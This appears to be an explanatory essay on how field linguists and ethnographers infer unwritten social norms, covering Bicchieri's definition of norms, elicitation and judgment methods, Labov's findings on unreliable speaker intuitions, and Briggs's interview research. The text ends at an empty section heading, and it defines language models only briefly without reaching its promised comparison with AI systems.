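# How field linguists and ethnographers infer unwritten norms, and how AI systems compare

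## What an unwritten norm is and why outsiders struggle to infer it

Every community has rules about what people may say and do, and most of them appear in no law, handbook or contract. People who grew up with these rules usually follow them without effort, and many cannot state them when a stranger asks. Field linguists and ethnographers have had to find such rules anyway. Field linguists work with speakers of a language to learn how it operates, often where nobody has written a grammar. Ethnographers, most of them anthropologists, live among a group and describe how its members live. Both depend on informants (linguists often say "consultants"), who are community members who give evidence to an outsider. Computer scientists now face a similar problem, because AI systems write, advise and act among people whose rules nobody has spelled out for those systems.

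Suppose a visitor stays with a family for two weeks and eats with them every evening. Each time, the grandmother, who is the eldest at the table, takes the first mouthful before the others begin. The visitor writes in a notebook that the eldest eats first. This accurately describes the fourteen dinners, but it may not be a rule of the house, because three different explanations fit what the visitor saw. The family may believe that the young should wait for the old. The grandmother may start promptly out of habit while the others settle themselves, with nobody caring who eats first. Or she may sit beside the kitchen door and get the dish first.

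### Norms and mere regularities

A norm is a standard that members of a group hold one another to. A regularity is something they usually do, whether or not anyone holds them to it. The notebook entry records a regularity. A norm could explain it, but so could a practical necessity, such as the dish having to pass the grandmother's chair, or a personal preference, such as her liking her food very hot.

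In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes norms from shared habits by asking whether a person's conduct depends on what they believe about other people. She brushes her teeth in the morning whether or not she expects anyone else to, but she would not even try to ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to ask for salaries based on seniority. Millions of people brush their teeth, so judging by numbers alone would make tooth-brushing look like a very strong norm.

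She builds this into a definition in the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*. Let R be a rule of behaviour, S a type of situation and P a population. S has to be a situation in which people's interests conflict but all could gain by cooperating. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P consists of people who satisfy two conditions:

1. They know that R exists and that it applies in situations of type S.
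2. They prefer to conform to R in those situations, provided that they believe (a) that enough of P conforms, and (b) that enough of P expects them to conform. For some people (b) must be stronger: they conform only if they believe that those others also want them to conform and may sanction them.

A sanction penalises a breach of a norm or rewards compliance, and can be as slight as a silence. Bicchieri calls the belief that others follow a norm an empirical expectation, and the belief that others think one should follow it a normative expectation. People follow the norm when enough of them hold both beliefs, so a norm can exist in a group that is not currently following it.

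The definition applies to the hungry grandson at the dinner table. He wants to start eating, but he waits because he thinks that his cousins will wait and that they would hold it against him if he didn't. If Bicchieri is right, he would start eating if he lost either belief. If the order of eating were only a habit, he would still wait even if he lost both.

In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) treats conventions, unlike norms, as resting on empirical expectations alone. People use a signalling code because nearly everyone else uses it, and a person who departs from it mostly hurts himself. Moral rules differ from both because people's allegiance to them does not depend on what others do. A person can reasonably excuse not paying his dues by pointing out that nobody else pays, but he cannot excuse killing prisoners by pointing out that others do it. Table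 manners are hard to classify, though the 2006 book lists rules of etiquette among the conventions. If waiting is no burden to anyone, the family's order of eating may be only a convention. If a hungry person has to hold back and the others would resent his starting, it is a norm in the sense that matters here.

The philosopher John Lawless argues in *Social Norms and Social Practices* that defining norms in terms of individual beliefs wrongly makes individuals' attitudes more basic than the norms themselves. Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises, put accountability at the centre. In their view, a norm is what lets people praise and blame one another for what they do. The choice of definition matters less to the visitor than to philosophers, because fourteen well-ordered dinners are not enough to establish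 a norm on either Bicchieri's account or Brennan's.

### Why watching is not enough

Normative expectations are beliefs about other people's beliefs, so they are hard to see, and a person's own opinion is a poor guide to them. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. Every landlord said he would rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would. In an extreme case, the whole group follows a norm that almost nobody likes because each person mistakes the others' compliance for approval. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. So the visitor could ask each member of the family in private whether the eldest ought to eat first, be told no every time, and still give offence by starting before the eldest.

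Prohibitions are even harder to infer. People mostly don't do what a norm forbids, and an observer cannot tell whether they avoid an act because it is forbidden or because it never occurs to them. Bicchieri's examples are staring at passers-by and touching people one doesn't know well during conversation. No law covers either, and newcomers learn about them by trial and error.

A norm can also shape behaviour when observers rarely see anyone comply with it. Bicchieri's example comes from Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were then starving. Turnbull reported that they mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and create a debt, and hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone with a claim to a share. An observer who looked for reciprocity by counting gifts would have found few, even though people's efforts to avoid these obligations were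 evidence of the norm.

### Knowing a rule without being able to state it

Outsiders may not be able to learn a norm by asking about it, because much of what people know about their own norms is tacit knowledge. It shows in what they do, but they may be unable to put it into words.

Grammar is the standard example. English speakers who want to swear in the middle of a word say "abso-bloody-lutely" and would never say "absolute-bloody-ly". Nobody taught them this. Few could explain to a learner that the insertion goes directly before the syllable with the main stress, but they know the rule in the sense that they can apply it and would hear at once if the learner broke it.

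Anthropologists extended the point from speech to conduct early on. The linguist Edward Sapir opened *The Unconscious Patterning of Behavior in Society* (1927) by conceding that it sounds paradoxical to speak of the unconscious in social activity, but argued that this is a paradox only if "social behavior" is read very literally. Hall's *The Silent Language* (1959) made the same observation about Americans abroad, who handle time according to an elaborate pattern without being conscious of it.

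Bicchieri argues that compliance is often automatic, and that people notice the beliefs that support it only when something upsets those beliefs. A truthful man could probably say whether he would go on telling the truth in a world where everyone lied, but he has probably never considered the question. The same would hold for the grandson. By Bicchieri's definition, his waiting follows a norm because his preference for it depends on what others do and think. He may not discover that it does until the visitor asks him, in which case his answer is partly a guess about himself.

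The comparison with grammar explains why insiders may be unable to state a rule, but it doesn't show that they are always trying to. Grammatical mistakes seldom do anyone material harm, whereas norms in Bicchieri's sense regulate conflicts of interest, and people have reasons not to be fully candid with a stranger about those.

### Goodenough's criterion and Geertz's objection

The American anthropologist Ward Goodenough turned the comparison with grammar into a research programme. *Ward H. Goodenough* (Kirch, 2015) recounts that he had studied structural linguistics at Yale before he went to Chuuk (then known as Truk), a group of Micronesian islands, as part of a large research project in 1947–48. He thought that learning how to behave must be much like learning how to speak, so he set out to write a "grammar of social behavior" using the methods linguists use to analyse an unwritten language.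 He soon got stuck because kin groups held the property, and he could not describe either kinship or property rights without first describing the other. He resolved this by studying transactions, the occasions when property changed hands, and treating both property rights and kin groups as their results.

In 1957 Ward Goodenough wrote that a society's culture is "whatever it is one has to know or believe" in order to act in a manner its members find acceptable. By this standard, an outsider who mastered a description of a culture should be able to get by in it without giving offence. The criterion also focuses on what people would accept rather than what they do on average, which is the difference between a norm and a regularity.

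Goodenough learned on Truk how easily a careful outsider can miss this. He and another anthropologist, John Fischer, both took household censuses there, but their classifications of where people lived after marriage differed significantly. In *The Distinction Between Ethnography and Ethnology and Other Issues in Cognitive Structuralism*, Appell (1973) reports Goodenough's explanation that the categories came from anthropology's comparative vocabulary, while the islanders chose where to live by their own criteria. Appell accepts that the distinction matters but warns against taking it to an extreme, because nobody can describe one system without referring to any other. The visitor at dinner has the same problem, since "eldest" is the visitor's word and the family may be thinking of the head of the house.

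The best-known attack on the criterion came from Clifford Geertz, in *Thick Description* (1973). He argued that if culture is what one must know to be acceptable, then describing it means writing "an ethnographic algorithm", a set of rules by which anyone could pass for a native. Geertz thought this confused the rules with the life people lead by using them. His main example is a story he heard in Morocco about events of 1912. Raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his guests. A traditional trade pact entitled Cohen to several times the value of his goods, so he went with an allied sheikh and a small armed party and seized the raiders' flocks. After long talks, the two sides settled on five hundred sheep. The French, who had abolished the pact on paper, then jailed Cohen as a spy and took the sheep. Geertz writes that "code does not determine conduct" and points out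 that somebody could have acted otherwise at every step. Cohen might have let the claim drop, the sheikh might have refused to back it, and the raiders' tribe might have decided to fight.

Goodenough could fairly reply that a grammar doesn't predict what anyone will say next either, and linguists don't count that against grammars. His criterion is about what would be acceptable, and several different moves by Cohen might have been. Another part of Geertz's argument is harder to answer. He borrows from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle the case of two boys who each contract an eyelid, one in an involuntary twitch and the other as a signal to a friend. A camera would record the same movement twice. Someone with a perfect list of rules about winking would still have to decide which boy had winked before applying any of them. Rules apply to kinds of situation, and using the list requires already being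 able to recognise those kinds. Similarly, the grandmother might take the first mouthful because it is her privilege or because she is checking the salt.

### What would settle the case

The visitor can do better than fourteen identical dinners by looking for occasions on which the three explanations come apart.

| What happens | If it is a norm | If it is her habit | If it is the seating plan |
|---|---|---|---|
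| The grandmother sits at the far end | The others pass the dish along and wait | She starts as promptly as ever, and nobody waits for her | Whoever has her old chair eats first |
| She comes late | The others wait, or ask her leave to begin | They begin | They begin |
| A cousin starts before her | Someone objects, teases him or goes quiet, or he apologises | No one reacts | No one reacts |
| The visitor asks what the neighbours would think of starting early | "They would think us rude" | Puzzlement | Puzzlement |

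None of these observations is conclusive. The family may say nothing to the cousin because they make allowances for him, or because his mother will speak to him later. Bicchieri also notes that groups may leave some social norms entirely unenforced. A sharp word might only mean that the dish is hot. How much the visitor should infer from each observation depends on how probable it is under each explanation, which norm-inference algorithms calculate explicitly.

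An outsider who knows that a norm exists may still not know which norm it is. Suppose the grandmother who eats first is the eldest, owns the house and says the blessing. A rule favouring any of the three would produce the same order at every family meal. If an older neighbour comes to dinner and eats first, the rule may favour age, or the family may serve guests first. The outsider also needs to see what happens with a younger guest. Such combinations arise slowly in ordinary life, which is one reason fieldwork takes so long.

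Researchers rely on several kinds of evidence. In elicitation, they give an informant a prepared task or question, such as whether a remark would suit a particular situation. They interview people about what they do and why. They watch for corrections, sanctions and open disputes, and compare informants to see how far they agree. They also have records of outsiders drawing the wrong conclusion.

AI systems work from different materials. A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Developers train it by running it over an enormous body of writing and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or on people's ratings of the model's answers, to change how it responds. An AI agent is a system in which a model also takes actions, such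 as running software or sending messages, and receives the results before choosing its next step.

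## Asking speakers for judgments instead of rules

Field linguists rarely ask speakers for a rule, because speakers can notice when a sentence breaks a rule they can't state. Instead, linguists ask whether a particular sentence would work in a particular situation. For example, an English speaker who couldn't define "the" can still reject "I have the headache".

The linguist Lisa Matthewson, in *Semantic fieldwork* (2022), includes an example that readers can judge for themselves. A minute after his birth, a baby who has so far only cried stops and smiles, and his father says, "He smiled again!" English speakers can tell that something is wrong with the remark. Matthewson asks them only for that judgment and leaves it to the linguist to work out that "again" presupposes an earlier smile.

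Speakers' own explanations still have some use. In *A practical epistemology for semantic elicitation in the field and elsewhere*, Jürgen Bohnemeyer (2011) recommends collecting the definitions people give for words, because they come with examples and much ethnographic detail. He treats these definitions only as a starting point, because people mix what a word means with what they know about the thing it names, and they seldom cover all of the word's uses.

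### From a translation to a verdict

Matthewson's *On the methodology of semantic fieldwork* (2004) describes the method, and *Linguistically establishing discourse context* (2013), by Scott AnderBois and Robert Henderson, builds on that account. The work usually starts with translation. The linguist asks a bilingual informant how to say, for instance, "I think it's going to rain". The reply gives the linguist some words and a sentence that the informant presumably finds acceptable, but it doesn't show what each part contributes. Matthewson calls a translation "a clue rather than a result".

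Next, the linguist builds new sentences out of the pieces and asks speakers whether each is possible in the language. Their answers are called grammaticality judgments. English speakers would reject "Dog the asleep is" in any situation, so there would be no point in testing when it is true.

Once the informant has accepted a sentence, the linguist describes a situation, says the sentence and asks the informant to judge it in that situation. In a truth judgment, the informant decides whether someone who said this would be telling the truth. In a felicity judgment, the informant decides whether the sentence suits the situation. The baby did smile, so his father said nothing false about that moment, but the remark still didn't suit the situation. The linguist then changes one detail of the situation, or one word, and asks again.

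Bohnemeyer gives an example of what speakers' judgments add to a translation. Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico, has a compound verb made from "extinguish" and "blow". Anyone translating a story about a candle would write "blew it out". Bohnemeyer tested a sentence that used this verb but added that the candle didn't go out. In English, "She blew out the candle, but it didn't go out" is a contradiction. Yucatec speakers didn't find their sentence contradictory, so the verb must mean something like blowing at a thing as if to put it out.

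### "The" as an unknown word

Suppose a linguist has learned the English words "dog", "asleep" and "a", and first hears "the" in the sentence "The dog is asleep". "The" might be a meaningless word that nouns require. It might mean "at least one", or mark something that is in view, already mentioned, or the only one of its kind around. All of these guesses fit when there is one sleeping dog that everyone can see and has been talking about, so the linguist has to find situations that fit some guesses but not others.

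| Situation | Sentence | Verdict | What the verdict rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dog is in view, asleep. Nobody has mentioned it. | "The dog is asleep." | Fine | "The" requires an earlier mention |
| Two dogs are in view, one asleep and one awake. Nobody has mentioned either. | "The dog is asleep." | Odd: "Which dog?" | "The" means "at least one", or adds nothing |
| No dog is in view, and the hearer knows of none. | "I met the dog on the bus." | Odd: "What dog?" | It is enough that the speaker has a certain dog in mind |
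| No dog is in view, but the speaker has just said, "A dog got on my bus." | "The dog sat next to me." | Fine | The dog has to be in view |
| No dog is in view, but the speaker has just said, "Two dogs got on my bus." | "The dog sat next to me." | Odd: "Which one?" | An earlier mention is enough |

The remaining guess, which the informant never had to state, is that "the dog" suits a situation in which speaker and hearer can settle on exactly one dog. The linguist should also try "A dog is asleep" with the two dogs in view. If the informant accepts it, the problem was "the" and not some other feature of the scene. The wording of a rejection also helps. If the only dog present is awake, the informant will answer "No, it's awake", which means that "The dog is asleep" is false. An informant who asks "Which dog?" is instead objecting that the sentence is infelicitous, meaning that it doesn't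 suit the situation.

Testing more sentences would complicate the result. A woman who arrives late at work can say "Sorry, the dog was sick" to a colleague who didn't know she had one, and the colleague will assume that she has exactly one dog. That kind of assumption is harder to make between strangers on a bus. So the verdict in the third row depends on how easily the hearer can make it, and a linguist who had tested only the apology would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

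### What a rejection adds

An informant ruled out two of the five guesses by rejecting a sentence about two dogs. Linguists call this negative evidence, meaning evidence that something is not possible. Recordings of conversation contain only what people said. A linguist could collect thousands of acceptable English sentences containing "the dog", and the absence of an unacceptable one might still be an accident.

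Matthewson works through the harder question of whether an evidential can attach to a noun. Evidentials, which many languages have, are markers that show how a speaker knows something, for example by seeing it or by hearing it from others. A linguist who elicits judgments can put an evidential on a noun, describe a suitable situation and ask speakers whether the sentence is acceptable, then repeat this with other evidentials and nouns. A linguist who only records speech has to wait for an example to come up. One clear example would show that the combination is possible, but no number of recordings could rule it out for certain. The languages that most need describing also have few recordings. St'át'imcets, a language of British Columbia that Matthewson studies, had about 98 fluent speakers in 2018. Someone also has to transcribe and translate every hour of talk.

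Some linguists nevertheless reject elicitation. Matthewson quotes R. M. W. Dixon's statement that grammatical elicitation "should play no role whatsoever in linguistic fieldwork", a view Alexandra Aikhenvald endorses in a 2018 handbook. She argues that invented sentences and translations produce artificial results and lead researchers to find English categories in every language they study. This is a real risk when a researcher only asks for translations. But a researcher who wrongly expects a language to work like English will find out sooner by asking speakers whether a sentence is acceptable.

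The visitor at the family dinner could use the same method by describing someone who starts eating before the grandmother and asking, "Would that be all right?" Like an invented sentence, the description lets the visitor ask about conduct they may never see.

### Why an informant may say no

AnderBois and Henderson reason that if an informant accepts a sentence in a well-described situation, the sentence is both true and felicitous there. This inference assumes that the informant isn't agreeing out of courtesy. A rejection is harder to interpret, because the informant may have rejected the sentence for a reason the linguist never thought of.

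Schooling often leads speakers to reject sentences they use themselves. An English speaker who says "Who did you give it to?" every day may reject it in an interview because a teacher once insisted on "To whom". William Labov notes in *Some principles of linguistic methodology* (1972) that many American linguists had assumed that only peoples with a written literature held such ideas of correct speech. Leonard Bloomfield had assumed this too, but showed in 1927 that it was wrong.

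People also reject sentences that are merely hard to follow. "The cheese the mouse the cat chased ate was stale" breaks no rule of English, but most listeners lose track because "the cat chased" sits inside a clause about the mouse, which sits inside a sentence about the cheese. People make the opposite mistake too, accepting sentences like "More people have been to Paris than I have," which sounds fine until they try to say what it means.

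Speakers' judgments can also change. Some sentences sound better each time a person hears them, an effect linguists call satiation, so an informant who has listened to twenty variants of a construction may no longer be a good judge of the next. Informants can change their minds between interviews too. Labov reports that the linguist Guy Carden checked 125 cases in which he had asked an informant the same question twice. The answer stayed the same in 99 and changed in 20, and the other six cases were unclear. Carden attributed nine of the changes to interview errors and two to systematic pressure, which left nine with no apparent cause. Labov thought this was consistent enough to support the study of other people's judgments, but it also means that a single judgment from one interview should not carry much weight.

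Informants may also answer a different question than the linguist meant to ask. If a linguist says a sentence and gives its intended meaning in Spanish, the informant may approve the sentence because the Spanish makes sense. The informant may also picture a different situation from the one the linguist intended. Bohnemeyer told Yucatec speakers about a man who was interrupted while singing, and asked whether the man had sung. He expected them to say yes, since a person who stops pushing a cart halfway has still pushed it. Most said no, because they had taken the verb to mean singing a song, and the man hadn't finished his. Bohnemeyer concludes that a response becomes evidence only once the linguist knows how the speaker understood the task and the material, and what the speaker meant by the reply.

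Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko have argued for proper experiments, with many participants who don't know the hypothesis, many sentences and a varied order. Matthewson agrees that fieldworkers should borrow from experimenters where they can, but doesn't accept that a more experimental method is always better. When a language has 98 fluent speakers, fieldworkers can't draw a large sample. They can still return to a sentence on another day, or ask which of two sentences is better, though Labov warns that offering a choice between two may suggest to an informant that both are possible.

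### Speakers who reject what they say

Speakers can misreport their own usage even when the linguist is careful and the speaker is relaxed and attentive. Labov found this in Philadelphia, where people say things like "Cars are sure expensive anymore", meaning that cars are expensive nowadays and once were not. *When Intuitions Fail* (Labov 1996) describes 12 speakers, identified by his team in 1973 and 1974, who used this "anymore" freely in conversation but rejected it whenever anyone asked. A builder named Jack Greenberg was so convincing that Labov accepted his denials as a true account of his grammar. Two weeks later, someone overheard Greenberg ask a plumber, "Do you know what's a lousy show anymore?" A 42-year-old woman said she had never heard the expression, although she had used it earlier in the same interview.

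Labov says he does not know why the form's speakers fail to recognise it. Embarrassment doesn't explain this, because he found the form in every class of white Philadelphia society and no sign that anybody looked down on it.

In other cases, ideas about proper speech are probably to blame. According to Labov, people most often end a conversation with "bye-bye", but they usually refuse to believe this when he shows them, because they think of the phrase as childish or effeminate. A linguist describing how English speakers say goodbye should trust the recordings here. Someone studying norms should also keep the denials, since they show what people think an adult ought to say. In *Some Observations on the Foundation of Linguistics*, Labov complains that his opponents' data consist of "speakers' opinions about how they should speak". Those opinions are part of what a researcher studying norms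 is looking for. Still, Greenberg's opinion about "anymore" didn't match any standard that his neighbours seem to have held him to.

Asking for judgments works less well with people whose dialect has lower status than another. Labov predicted in 1972 that their answers would shift irregularly towards the dominant dialect, or sometimes away from it. One test used the stressed "been" of African American Vernacular English, which linguists write as BIN. "She BIN married" means that she married long ago and is still married, whereas "She's been married" in other kinds of English suggests that she no longer is. In 1975, John Rickford asked adults in West Philadelphia whether the woman in the first sentence was married now. Black respondents said yes, the correct answer in the dialect, 85% of the time, and white respondents 37%.

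A later survey, in 1984, put the same question to 214 people, most of them students at the University of Pennsylvania. Far fewer of the black respondents said yes this time. Those from mostly black schools gave the dialect's answer only slightly more often than white respondents who had little contact with black people, even though they knew card games such as tonk, which hardly any of the white respondents had heard of. The 23 white respondents with many black friends or schoolmates gave that answer significantly more often than either group of black respondents. Labov's explanation is that life at the university had overlaid the black students' judgments, and that the white group was reporting what it had heard others say. Twenty-three people is a small group, but the result is evidence against assuming that insiders always give more reliable judgments.

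Asking people to list a sentence's meanings worked even less well. In the same survey, about half of the respondents said "She ain't like me" could mean "She doesn't like me", though Labov says nobody uses it that way. Almost nobody listed "She didn't like me", which the sentence can mean in African American Vernacular English.

Labov worries that nobody can predict when speakers' judgments will be wrong, though he does not think they usually are. He compares judgments to a ruler on which a reading of 5 is occasionally a 2 or a minus 8. As a working principle, he proposes that where people use a form more consistently than they judge it, a description should follow the use. He adds that when speakers disagree, the judgments of anyone who knows the theory at stake should not count.

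Linguists can also infer a speaker's judgment without asking for it. Two of Labov's students, Karins and Nagy, played listeners a story in which a mailman and an old lady fight over money while a policewoman and a big strong guy stand nearby. The story ended with either "Which one would you want to help?" or "Which one would you wanna help?" The first question can ask either whom to help or who should do the helping. Syntacticians had claimed that "wanna" rules out the second reading. Of the 39 people who heard "want to", 32 answered with one of the bystanders, compared with 27 of the 77 who heard "wanna". The restriction is therefore real, but about a third of those who heard "wanna" ignored it.

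The drawback of trusting use over judgments is that many forms are rare. *When intuitions don't fail*, a study of Scots that combines judgments with recorded speech, gives this as a reason for sociolinguists to take up elicitation. For example, a researcher named Dayton spent four years in an all-black community in West Philadelphia and wrote down 490 uses of BIN, far more than all other studies together. Yet three of the five constructions that Rickford's informants had ranked as most acceptable never occurred. Labov thinks it unlikely that the occasion to use them never arose, but he can't rule it out.

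### The observer's paradox

Listening has its own difficulty, which Labov named the observer's paradox. Linguists want to know how people talk when nobody is observing them, but they can only find out systematically by observing them.

Labov derives the observer's paradox from a few claims about style. Everyone has more than one way of speaking and moves between them according to how much attention they pay to their speech. The style that gets the least attention, which Labov calls the vernacular, is also the most regular, so it is the best evidence of a community's grammar. But a stranger with a recorder makes people attend to how they talk, so the conditions needed for a good recording, a microphone and a willing speaker, tend to suppress the vernacular.

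Labov's solutions all draw speakers' attention away from how they are talking. He asked people about a time when they had thought they were going to die, because few can tell that story while minding their grammar. He recorded groups of friends, who are under pressure to talk to one another as they usually do. In New York department stores, he asked shop assistants for something he knew was on the fourth floor, to hear whether they pronounced the r's in "fourth floor", and they never knew they were in a study. Each method reduces the observer's effect without removing it. The dinner visitor has a harder problem, because a family may stay on its best behaviour as long as a guest is at the table.

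### Which language to ask in

Before an informant can judge whether a sentence fits a situation, someone has to describe that situation in some language. Zellig Harris and Carl Voegelin suggested in 1953 that elicitation should always take place in the language under study, because the contact language might influence the answers. Matthewson replied in 2004 that describing the situation in a contact language has only a negligible effect. Informants who translate may produce a rarer or stiffer sentence than they would otherwise use, but she knew of no evidence that they produce ungrammatical ones. AnderBois and Henderson add that a judgment task is safer than translation, since the informant needs only the facts of the situation and can ignore the wording.

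Their own fieldwork shows that the choice can still matter, and that either option can be the better one. AnderBois studied two Yucatec sentences that both translate as "I think it's going to rain" and differ only in a small ending, *-e'*, on the verb "think". Earlier grammarians had treated the ending as optional, and Spanish translations gave no reason to doubt them. AnderBois suspected that the two sentences answered different questions. He asked seven students, all native speakers of both Yucatec and Spanish, to choose the best reply to a question in Spanish. When the question was whether it would rain, they almost unanimously preferred the sentence with *-e'*. When the question was whether the speaker thought it would rain, they preferred the one without. Some of them had accepted both sentences when judging each one alone, so the comparison revealed a difference that yes-or-no judgments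 had missed.

Asking in Spanish allowed him to leave the ending out. He could not have run this test properly in Yucatec, because a Yucatec speaker who asks "Do you think it will rain?" has to use one of the two forms, and a matching reply might only have echoed the question.

Henderson made the opposite choice in Guatemala. Kaqchikel has a verb ending, *-la'*, for doing something to things one at a time. "I hugged the children" with this ending is false if the speaker gave them a group hug. Henderson wanted to know whether the ending also requires each person to deal with every object. He described two workers who each looked through half of a pile of weavings, then gave a sentence meaning "Two workers looked through the weavings one by one". All four speakers judged it true, so the ending doesn't require each worker to inspect every weaving.

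Henderson's description was in Kaqchikel and used *-la'* itself. The nearest Spanish phrase, *uno por uno*, can't describe showing someone the parts of a single weaving, as *-la'* can. If the speakers had said no after a Spanish description, Henderson would not have known whether the problem was the sentence or the paraphrase. But repeating the ending may have nudged them towards a yes, a risk that AnderBois avoided. The result would be stronger if the same speakers had said no after another, similar description.

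Advocates of monolingual fieldwork want researchers to learn the language they are studying and work entirely in it. *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork* (Thomas, 2020) traces the long controversy over whether to do this or rely on interpreters and a shared language. Kenneth Pike used to demonstrate the approach on stage, starting with a speaker he had never met and a few objects to point at. Its defenders argue that researchers who have to get by in the language notice how people use it and avoid being swayed by ready-made translations. Language models that read an unknown language through English can be swayed in the same way.

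AnderBois and Henderson give some support to this side. Informants who discuss sentences in their own language volunteer more comments in it, and these can reveal things the linguist hadn't thought to ask about. Some people also dislike the contact language. When Henderson introduced a Kaqchikel woman to a linguist who greeted her in Spanish, she turned her shoulder to him and carried on in Kaqchikel. But a strict monolingual rule would have spoiled the Yucatec test, and a researcher with a shaky command of the language may describe the wrong situation. AnderBois and Henderson therefore recommend no fixed rule, but ask researchers to report which language they used and why, so that others can judge whether it mattered.

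Using pictures and films doesn't entirely avoid the dispute, because speakers have to interpret them too. *A guide to stimulus-based elicitation for semantic categories* (Majid, 2012) explains how to work with them. Bohnemeyer cites a drawing that Westerners see as a galloping horse but Arrernte children in central Australia saw as a dead horse lying in the dirt. A speaker of Desano, in the Amazon, kept describing filmed scenes with the marker for hearsay, apparently because seeing something on a screen did not count as witnessing it.

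### Whether anyone can do without judgments

Bohnemeyer's starting point, which he calls the Prime Directive, is that no linguist should rely on their own intuitions as the only source of evidence. He contrasts this with the idea, for which he cites Matthewson (2004), that nobody can study meaning without a native speaker's intuitions. If he is right, linguists who study their own language have no more authority than outsiders.

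Matthewson and Bohnemeyer both ask speakers for judgments, and neither would let a linguist's own intuition settle a question. Matthewson's evidence on St'át'imcets and Gitksan comes from consultants, and Bohnemeyer says that fieldworkers have to rely on consultants' intuitions about whether a description fits a situation. They differ over how much judgments can establish. In 2004 Matthewson held that judgments of truth and felicity are the only legitimate kinds of judgment about meaning. Bohnemeyer counts judgments as one of seven kinds of elicitation, alongside tasks such as describing a picture, acting out a sentence or inventing a situation in which one would say it.

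Bohnemeyer's best case for the other kinds is a large set of Mayan word roots for how objects can hang, lean, lie or be stuck. European languages mostly lack such words, so a linguist does not know in advance which differences in meaning matter, and cannot write sentences for speakers to judge that would test them. Bohnemeyer instead gave speakers objects such as ropes, asked them to put each one into the positions the words describe, and filmed the results.

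A demonstration with a rope shows one thing that a word covers, but not the limits of its meaning. To find those limits, a fieldworker needs a case that a speaker rejects. Children seem to manage without many such rejections, since adults often don't tell them which sentences are wrong, so a learner can probably acquire a language without ever eliciting a judgment. But children take years to do it, and they don't have to show anyone their evidence. Bohnemeyer points out that a fieldworker can ask the speaker directly.

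## How interviews distort the answers they collect

An interview is a social event, and every community has norms about who may question whom, about what, and when. A fieldworker who breaks those norms will usually still get a reply, but the informant may be reacting to the bad manners rather than the question.

People who grew up with forms, tests and opinion polls seldom notice that answering questions is a skill. Allen Grimshaw's conference report for the American Social Science Research Council, *Language as Obstacle and as Data in Sociological Research* (1969), describes middle-class white Americans as practised at fitting their answers to a questioner's categories. Elsewhere, the same questions may insult people or mean nothing to them, and in many societies only certain people are supposed to give certain information. If the visitor at the family dinner asks a ten-year-old why the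 grandmother eats first, the child may shrug because he doesn't know, or because it isn't a child's place to explain the family to a guest.

### Twelve questions in Córdova

The anthropologist Charles Briggs encountered such a norm in the early 1970s, when he was 19 and just starting college. He describes it in a conversation with Judith Eckert and Georgios Coussios, *Decolonizing knowledge production in and through interview research* (2025). Briggs spent two weeks with George and Silvianita López in Córdova, a small village in northern New Mexico. The couple carved wooden saints, birds and trees, which they sold to tourists and museums. They asked him to write a book telling their side of the story. Their customers saw the carvings as the work of a primitive, pious people who lived close to nature. The Lópezes said they carved because the US government and rich Anglo-Americans had taken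 the villagers' land, and the income let them stay at home instead of cleaning for white bosses at the Los Alamos laboratory.

Briggs read what he could about interviewing and came back with his parents' cassette recorder, a small microphone and a list of 12 questions. One evening he asked George López how he had begun carving, which seemed a harmless way to start. López looked at the ceiling and answered "quién sabe", or "who knows". Briggs then asked his second question, how López's father, who had founded the local carving trade, had begun, and got the same reply. He never asked the third question, and went back to his trailer convinced that his career was over.

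For the next few days, he could think of nothing better to do than sit in the Lópezes' kitchen and watch them carve. Without intending to, he had started behaving like a learner. He concluded in *Learning How to Ask* (1986) that young people in Córdova were expected to learn from their elders by watching and imitating them, and to ask questions only when they knew enough to ask about the work in hand. At 19, he had reversed the roles by starting with a prepared list of questions and deciding what the old man should talk about next.

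A survey researcher would have recorded López's reply as "don't know", which makes no sense for a question about his own life. Unwillingness can't explain the reply either, because the Lópezes had asked for the book themselves. But Briggs could not have worked out from that evening alone which norm he had broken. The microphone, the hour, the subject or the interviewer's age might have put López off. Briggs based his explanation on more than a decade of fieldwork in the area, during which he compared his recorded interviews with how people talked on other occasions.

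### Learning how to ask

In most places, what one person may tell another depends on their ages, their sex, how they are related and how well they know each other. Interviews attract researchers because they seem to offer a way around these restrictions and let the interviewer choose the topics. In the book's third chapter, *Interview techniques vis-à-vis native metacommunicative repertoires*, Briggs argues that this never fully works, because informants keep applying their own rules for talk during the interview.

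Briggs's remedy is to reverse the usual order of work. Most researchers start with interviews and look into local ways of speaking only when something goes wrong. *The acquisition of metacommunicative competence*, the next chapter, objects that this uncovers local norms piecemeal, as they happen to cause problems. He would first find out how people in the community ask, teach and tell, and then compare those habits with what an interview requires. An earlier article, *Learning how to ask* (1984), studies how Spanish speakers in rural New Mexico acquire these skills themselves.

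A 2019 chapter, *Looking for rapport in the metacommunicative features*, divides the procedure into four phases:

1. Learn how people in the community ask for and pass on information.
2. Design methods that suit what was learned.
3. During each interview, pay attention to what the interview itself is doing to the conversation.
4. Analyse the recording as a whole before picking out individual statements, and look at what people were doing with their words besides stating facts.

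According to the same chapter, the book influenced later research on interviews, but few researchers analyse their recordings in the way it recommends. This is unfortunate because that analysis, the fourth phase, is the only one a researcher can still carry out after making the mistake. On Briggs's tape, two identical replies in a row were a sign that López was responding to the interview situation rather than the question.

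Interviewers can hardly collect some kinds of knowledge at all. Elders in Córdova use proverbs to make a point about something that has just happened, so when an interviewer asks for a proverb, the elder has no event to make a point about. The visitor at the dinner table could therefore spend the first week noting which questions the cousins ask, whom they ask, and which questions the adults ignore.

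Briggs's procedure is slow and looks circular, since researchers have to learn some norms before they can ask about any. In *Listen before you leap*, he says that interviewing is highly useful and that he doesn't want researchers to give it up. Unlike a police officer questioning a suspect, they can begin with what they can observe, ask a few questions that fit, and use the answers to improve the next ones.

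### Answering yes without agreeing

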